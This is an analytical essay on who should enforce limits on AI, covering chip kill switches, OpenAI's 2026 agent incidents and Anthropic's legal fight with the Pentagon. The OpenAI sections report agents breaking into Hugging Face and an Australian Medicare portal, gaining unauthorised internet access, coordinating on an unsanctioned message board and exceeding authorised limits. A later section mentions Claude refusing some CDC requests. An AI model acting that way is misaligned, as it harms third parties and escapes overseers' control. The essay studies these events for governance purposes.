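In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. He argued that a hidden control would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, which the American government promoted in the 1990s and which would have let officials decrypt phone calls. The government abandoned the chip after researchers found flaws in it. Reber accepted tools that let owners find or erase their phones, because the owners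 choose to use them.

The security objection is serious because the same switch would have to be in lawfully sold chips. Someone who stole the key that authorises a shutdown might disable chips in hospitals and banks in many countries at once. Engineers can replace faulty software in days, but a flaw in the chip's circuits may last as long as the chip. Engineers could reduce the risk by requiring two separate organisations to approve each command, or by making each command work on only one listed chip. More safeguards would make the switch slower to use in an emergency.

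Nvidia also had a commercial reason for its position. A few days before Reber's post, Chinese regulators had questioned the company about possible backdoors in a chip it sold in China, and foreign customers might well avoid a product that the US government could switch off. The security argument may still be right, but it applies much less strongly to location software, because a false location report cannot by itself stop a hospital's computers. Nvidia's later use of such software is therefore consistent with its refusal to build an off switch, even if it fits less well with the industry's earlier doubts about tracking.

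A chip-level switch would add little control over a model hosted in a cooperative data centre, because the operator can already disconnect the machines. It would matter most when the operator refused to shut the model down or had stolen the chips. In those cases officials would also need to know which chips were running the model.

### Few suppliers and nowhere else to go

Supporters of enforcement through computing power point out that a regulator would need to watch only a small number of companies. Officials can also count and withhold chips because they are physical objects, unlike files, which can be copied and sent anywhere. Nvidia's partner programme partly supports this view, because the company could impose tracking across a region by threatening to withhold a privilege that cloud companies want.

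But a few suppliers cannot enforce a restriction if they disagree about it. Microsoft is one of the largest cloud companies, yet Unit 8200 could still plan to move its recordings to another provider. To stop the surveillance, Microsoft's main competitors would also have had to refuse to host the recordings, either by choice or because a government forced them to. The same is true of a dangerous training run if the developer can afford to move it.

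If all the suppliers did refuse, even a customer with a good case would have nowhere else to go. Cutting off a customer works best when the customer has no reasonable alternative, and that is half of Wertheimer's test for coercion. Suppliers could no longer argue, as Microsoft could, that the customer was free to go elsewhere. So the more effective enforcement by suppliers becomes, the harder it is to treat as a private company's ordinary choice of customers, and the more it needs the public rules and independent review that defenders of public monopoly ask for.

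Government control would not guarantee that review. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from much of the statute that normally lets people challenge American agencies in court, although constitutional claims remain possible. Foreign companies have no vote in American elections, and few of them could find another source of comparable chips. The government has also changed course several times. It published a worldwide licensing system for chips in January 2025, then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft rule that would again have required approval for exports anywhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A data centre takes years to build, so its owner could comply with every rule in force when construction began and still need a new licence by the time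 it opened.

A right to appeal government decisions would also leave out many decisions that matter to customers, because suppliers make them. Nvidia has removed half of the Asian companies it had approved in advance to buy its chips, and has asked buyers not to rent more than half of their computing power to Chinese firms. It says identifying suspicious companies is the government's job, while some officials accuse it of overlooking warning signs. A company that Nvidia dropped by mistake could find Nvidia and the government each holding the other responsible. To give that company an effective remedy, the law would have to make both suppliers and officials explain such refusals, and let someone independent of both reverse them.

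## OpenAI stops its own agents, July to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Unlike Microsoft and Nvidia, which had to judge whether somebody else was breaking the rules, OpenAI had to judge itself. It had caused the harm, held most of the evidence, and was the only party that could switch the agents off.

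### From the break-in to the first shutdown

OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill and had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and told the public on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack with its own test.

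Unusual activity inside OpenAI's network set off the company's security alarm on 19 July. Staff began stopping the test runs, and the next day they traced the Hugging Face attack to their own agents. They found out when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

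OpenAI itself decided to stop the runs and later to deactivate and encrypt the experimental model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) says it notified Hugging Face and regularly briefed its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. It also filed a serious-incident report under the EU's AI Act, though Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one. No authority appears to have ordered any of these steps.

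Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its servers by the time OpenAI acted. Hugging Face needed no public mandate to do this, since even Kant allows people to repel an attacker on their own judgement. OpenAI had the better controls, but it did not notice the problem until eight days after the break-in began.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. On 18 August it announced it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run stayed on hold and that OpenAI also paused many other jobs until it could move them to safer systems.

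OpenAI acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research". Smaller training runs continued, and the company's products stayed online. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the largest run restarted on 28 August. GPT-6 Astra began reaching selected customers on 3 September. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the group believes this may have broken California law.

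OpenAI also now requires the staff on duty to pause an activity when its monitoring system sends a severe alert, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping when in doubt is a sensible rule for people under pressure to keep an expensive experiment going, though OpenAI can change it whenever it likes.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Four days later, a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training of its most capable models. On 25 September, it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026).

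The second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. Again, the company decided when to stop, whether the fixes were sufficient and when to resume.

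On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story that Reuters relayed, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. No regulator is reported to have asked OpenAI to shelve the release.

None of these steps was coercive. OpenAI stopped its own machines, no customer lost a service, and OpenAI bore most of the burden. Even someone who believes that only public authorities should enforce restrictions on AI can accept that a company may stop its own experiment. The dispute is over whether OpenAI may continue the experiment, since the next people whose servers its agents enter will not have consented.

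### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI asked the research organisations METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied the agents' actions and reasoning, and how some 1,200 agents cooperated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Their report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

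The reviewers also checked what OpenAI removed from their text. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is useful, but it covers only the material within their assignment, which OpenAI limited to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

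Those dates cover the attack but leave out much of OpenAI's conduct. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. The period also ends six days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion into its network. The reviewers could therefore say much about why the agents attacked, but they had no comparable assignment to find out why the company was slow to stop them.

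OpenAI published a report acknowledging several missed warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also said that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It already monitored many of its training runs in a similar way but had not applied this monitoring to these tests, so its better access to the facts did not help until it decided to look.

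A LessWrong commenter, replying to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted reviewers to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a milder proposal from METR, which wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

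OpenAI has since widened access through a pilot, announced in November, that lets METR, Apollo Research and two other groups study experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Apollo may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property.

### The Medicare portal

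Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days. The Australian government did not notice its own, and depended on OpenAI to report them.

On 18 June, American time, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

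OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of old tests and training runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in parliament, found that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, took almost 36 hours to notice the email. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

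The company therefore waited at least four weeks after finding the breach, and the government took more than another week to pass on the news. In between, on 26 August, OpenAI published its long report on the Hugging Face attack.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began with an apology. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said that OpenAI had waited to give a warning because it wanted to understand the facts first, but now thought it better to warn people even with partial information. His explanation is plausible for a new kind of accident, but waiting also delayed the bad publicity, and nobody outside the company can tell how much that influenced the decision.

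Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of data. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about unauthorised activity by its agents. A regulator could not have conducted this review without OpenAI's records, and few could have afforded it.

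In October, the Australian government was still considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It is also considering mandatory reporting of AI security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Inquiries after the event

American officials also acted after the agents had stopped. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after the company had detected the behaviour, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Senators from both parties sent separate requests for information, ABC News reports in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

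At a hearing of his subcommittee on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for harm from faulty products, as other manufacturers do. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public reporting of incidents. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the voluntary safety accord that the White House had just signed with AI companies, because a company could stop feeling bound by it. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, though a bill on shutdown powers, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed.

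The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, started an investigation over the summer. In mid-October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. It wants documents about incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing material. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency reportedly plans to question top executives. Subpoenas can force a company to hand over evidence that METR had to request. But consumer law fits these incidents poorly, because Hugging Face and Services Australia were not harmed as OpenAI's customers. Such an investigation may depend on whether the company misled people about its safeguards.

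The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created on 4 October to recommend how to oversee AI. The group's head, Jay Clayton, says companies are responsible if their products hack websites, and that the public wants to see the government as "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The group has since called reporting and fixing incidents a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that nobody has explained how the government would check compliance or punish a company that did not report an incident.

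Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection law, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own case on 16 November. He alleges at least 80 incidents, and claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and obstructed his inquiry by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted emails. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) also reports the company's reply that it has investigated openly and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has tested the allegations.

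Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models. A few days earlier, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups had asked a court to suspend AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* (2026). If either case succeeds, a judge would set limits that developers have so far set for themselves. California's case began four months after the attack, which is far too late for an emergency, but it may still be in time to govern the next round of tests.

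### Anthropic withholds a model and drops a promise

Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a limited group of companies and other organisations so they could repair their systems first.

Anthropic itself chose to withhold the product. Nobody was entitled to a product it had never sold, so withholding it was not coercive by Wertheimer's test. It is harder to justify letting a private firm choose the partners. A company with early access could look for its own weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool, while a hospital that Anthropic left out had no official decision to appeal.

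Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that unconditional promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

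A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and the others continue, the most capable models may end up with less careful owners. This resembles Kant's problem of assurance, and a law that made every developer pause under the same conditions would solve it, at least within one country.

But the change also removed a standard that outsiders could use to judge Anthropic. Anthropic still held back Mythos Preview without the old promise, but that does not show what it would do if a rival were about to release something similar. OpenAI's promise also leaves the decision to OpenAI, since it applies "whenever we find" that going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk.

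Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not defend this arrangement as permanent. In a television interview quoted in The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026), he called it "very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and he supported regulation. He also feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and said he would prefer to hand control to a group of democracies.

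### Who decides on a restart

In an emergency, a developer knows more than a regulator and can act faster. OpenAI could stop its test runs as soon as it understood the alert, while the FTC's subpoenas arrived about three months later. Even a regulator with full legal power over OpenAI in July would have needed OpenAI or Hugging Face to tell it that something was wrong.

Locke's objection counts against letting OpenAI police its own agents, because the company had an interest in every decision. A long pause would delay products and help competitors, and a full disclosure would invite lawsuits. OpenAI still gave up weeks of training and a planned release, and it reported a breach that Australia might never have found. But it also chose the period that reviewers could examine and waited weeks to warn Services Australia.

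The objection is much weaker against stopping than against restarting. A developer that stops a test that turns out to be harmless mostly hurts itself, but restarting too early may harm strangers, and there is usually time for somebody else to check that decision first. A law could leave emergency stops to the developer but require it to warn victims within days and get outside approval before resuming after a serious incident.

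That approval would depend on people who could judge the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. By then, training had been running again for three weeks. An official with a veto would have had to find specialists to test the repairs or accept OpenAI's claim without a test.

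## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's response

Unlike OpenAI, whose pauses restricted only itself, Anthropic tried to restrict how the US military used its AI. In early 2026, the US government responded by trying to exclude the company from all federal work. One court has since struck down most of that response, while another has upheld part of it under a different law.

### The contract and its two limits

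In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a national security version that Anthropic supplied through partner companies. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

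The department had looser terms than ordinary customers. It could use Claude for offensive hacking and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

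In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

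Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Anthropic's expertise supports some of these arguments better than others. A manufacturer probably knows more than the buyer about whether its product will fail at a task, so by Raz's test, the department would have had reason to defer to Anthropic on that question. But whether the law permits too much surveillance is a political question, and knowing how to build a model gives a company no special authority to answer it.

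Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, an officer who had to call a company during an attack might reasonably consider that a veto, even if the company meant the offer as a concession.

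### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, after newspapers had reported the dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them.

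He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar the company from working with the department, its partners or any other federal agency. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* notes that officials have traditionally associated this label with foreign adversaries.

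Hegseth also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later thought this threat was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, which makes depending on it especially dangerous, but an official who really expected the company to tamper with its models would be unlikely to force it to supply more of them.

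Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that month that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If he was right, the two sides disagreed less about how the military should use Claude than about who had the authority to prohibit particular uses.

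### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounting. Hegseth also ordered Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months, although he had just called it a danger to national security.

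Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The department's entire written case for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated one working day after Hegseth's announcement. Department rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael said his own office had taken over that work for AI. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, therefore also decided whether the company was dangerous, which is the kind of judging in one's own case that Locke objected to.

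In his memorandum, Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. One, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under this law can go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The other, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010. Anthropic challenged the use of this second statute, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, before Lin in California.

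| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct that creates it | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

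Both statutes let the secretary exclude a supplier only if doing so is necessary to protect national security and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the orders before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

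### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin held that § 3252 covers hidden attacks, such as a supplier planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated openly what it would not permit, and she wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". This seems right on the law's wording. A saboteur relies on the customer not knowing what the product will do, but a customer who has been told a product's limits can buy something else.

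She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

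Michael's memorandum was strong evidence of motive because he wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly through its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had recorded no supply chain concern during years of working with Anthropic, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public. The government replied that it acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin pointed out that the same limits had been in force for two years, during which officials gave Anthropic high security clearances.

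Lin also held that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process required the government to tell Anthropic its reasons and let the company respond before excluding it. A chance to respond might have changed the result, because Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, and the company could have explained that it had no means of doing so.

The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Lin also found that Hegseth had asserted that milder measures were unavailable, without any sign that he had considered them. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the department free to choose another AI supplier.

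### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The case in Washington was narrower. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) describes it on the cover as a challenge to the department's § 4713 notice, so the judges were not reviewing Trump's order to every agency or Hegseth's ban on private business.

According to the National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion held that Anthropic "manipulated" the design and operation of Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's reasons did not matter. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something, which requires no bad intention.

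The majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no bad motive under § 3252, because words such as "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility. The courts therefore do not contradict each other on what the two laws mean. The majority also upheld Hegseth's finding on milder measures, because it thought he could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of every system that used Claude. It doubted that the label had harmed Anthropic more than an ordinary contract termination for the same reasons would have.

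Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review, she argued that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct, because it ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts. A broader reading, she argued, would let the government exclude any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says instead that she thought Anthropic did meet the statutory definition. That looks like a mistake, because it would remove the reason for her dissent. Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, reported that she had called the department's action "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

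In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" even though it could have copied a narrower definition it already had, which supports the broad reading. But if any deliberate control over how a product works counts as manipulation, Congress had little need to mention sabotage or malice, which supports the narrow reading.

The majority's reading also covers ordinary business practices. The National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. The government could call that ability a supply chain risk, and could say the same of an app developer's ability to send out updates. Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could apply to all of them. The law still requires the secretary to show that exclusion is necessary, but that is a weak safeguard if the courts largely accept his judgement.

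### Where the courts cannot both be right

The two courts reached opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same history. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had removed Anthropic because of the contract dispute. It noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that officials kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin thought the continued talks showed that officials could accept Anthropic's private position and were punishing the company for making it public.

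The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different things. A contract dispute can explain why the department would remove Claude from its own systems, since it no longer wanted a product with those limits, but not why the housing finance regulator or an army contractor's accountants should also stop using it. The wider orders are therefore stronger evidence of punishment than the § 4713 exclusion alone. But Michael's complaint about the press concerned the supply chain risk itself, and that is harder to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's conclusion.

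The courts also differed over due process. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the government needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. Lin saw no emergency, and the department's timetable supports her. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, enough time to send Anthropic the memorandum and read its reply.

For now, the § 4713 exclusion stands. The department can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The National Law Review says it is unclear whether the exclusion covers, for example, a contractor's personnel software, so some firms may drop Anthropic altogether. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

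On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have the same three judges or the full court reconsider its ruling. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also said the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation and that the ruling conflicted with the court's own precedents on due process. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, as Foretek reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

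On 18 November, the government urged the full court not to rehear the case, saying that it raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). That claim is hard to accept if the majority's definition covers most companies that can update their software.

### Refusing to sell, training a refusal and disabling a model

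Officials described Anthropic's conduct as seizing a veto over the military. That description runs together three things a supplier might do.

A company might refuse to sell for a particular purpose, as Anthropic did when it kept the two limits in its contract. By Wertheimer's test, Anthropic did not coerce the department, because the department had no right to Claude on terms Anthropic had never accepted and, by Hegseth's account, had many other vendors. Microsoft similarly cut off some services to Unit 8200 after deciding that the unit had broken Microsoft's terms.

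A supplier might also train the model to refuse requests, which stops the work even if the contract permits it. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling concerns this second kind of act. The court reasonably worries that soldiers may not discover what a model will refuse until they need an answer. But that risk depends heavily on what the supplier has disclosed. If the department knows about a refusal, it can test for it and decide whether to buy the model. A hidden refusal would be much closer to sabotage. Because the majority treats the supplier's motive as irrelevant, its definition applies equally to disclosed and hidden refusals.

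The third possibility is that the supplier changes or disables a model already in use. The record on this point strongly supports Anthropic. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and the model does not change on its own. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before the department allows it to operate. Claude Gov gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software that produces them cannot block anything.

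Two Anthropic executives supplied this evidence, so it was not neutral, but the government offered nothing to rebut it. On 17 March Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the danger of future updates. The government eventually told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

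The department's remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly build something harmful into a new version, which testing cannot completely rule out. During the argument in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", and Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every developer's models have this problem, and the government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's were no riskier than comparable models. The department also controls which new versions it installs.

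Anthropic therefore had less control over the Pentagon's use of Claude than over almost any other customer's. It could restrict that use only through a contract clause, whereas it could withdraw Claude from a translation agency, for example, within minutes.

### The terms rivals accepted

Hegseth's January memorandum made "any lawful use" a standard term for every AI supplier, so any competitor that signed under that policy had to accept it. Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power". Neither statement shows that every competitor gave up all its safeguards.

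OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memorandum that reached the press on 4 March, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the department had supposedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". His description is poor evidence of what the layer does, because he was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, and Lin's order does not set out OpenAI's terms.

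OpenAI accepted the clause on lawful use but kept a technical safeguard, if the layer can block requests. Anthropic rejected the clause but had no technical means of enforcing its two limits. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", a layer that blocks requests could be a supply chain risk. The department agreed to OpenAI's arrangement, so it presumably does not regard the layer as one. A company's position under § 4713 may therefore depend less on what its product does than on whether officials have objected to it.

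Employees of competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

### Who decides how the state uses force

The argument for the department starts from the premise that citizens should control how their country uses force. Americans elect the president and Congress, which funds the armed forces and passes the laws that restrain them, but they did not elect Amodei. If his company may forbid a lawful operation, the makers of satellites and engines may do the same, and a commander planning an attack would have to consult every supplier.

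Kant's argument implies that a public authority, rather than one private party, should make the rules for how a state defends its people. If the law permits too much surveillance, Congress should change it. A contract clause is a fragile protection for Americans' privacy because the company could trade it away in the next negotiation.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) makes the most persuasive version of this case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not become embedded in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations.

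The argument for Anthropic is that elected officials command the armed forces, but this doesn't give them a claim on everyone's work. If an engineer refuses to build a weapon, the government can still hire another engineer. If a company had to assist with anything lawful, it could refuse only when the state had already broken the law, and the state's own lawyers would usually be the first to judge whether it had. In cases of domestic surveillance, the government has an interest in that judgment because it would be conducting the surveillance. Refusing to help can also stop an abuse before it starts, whereas a court can usually act only after someone has discovered the abuse and sued.

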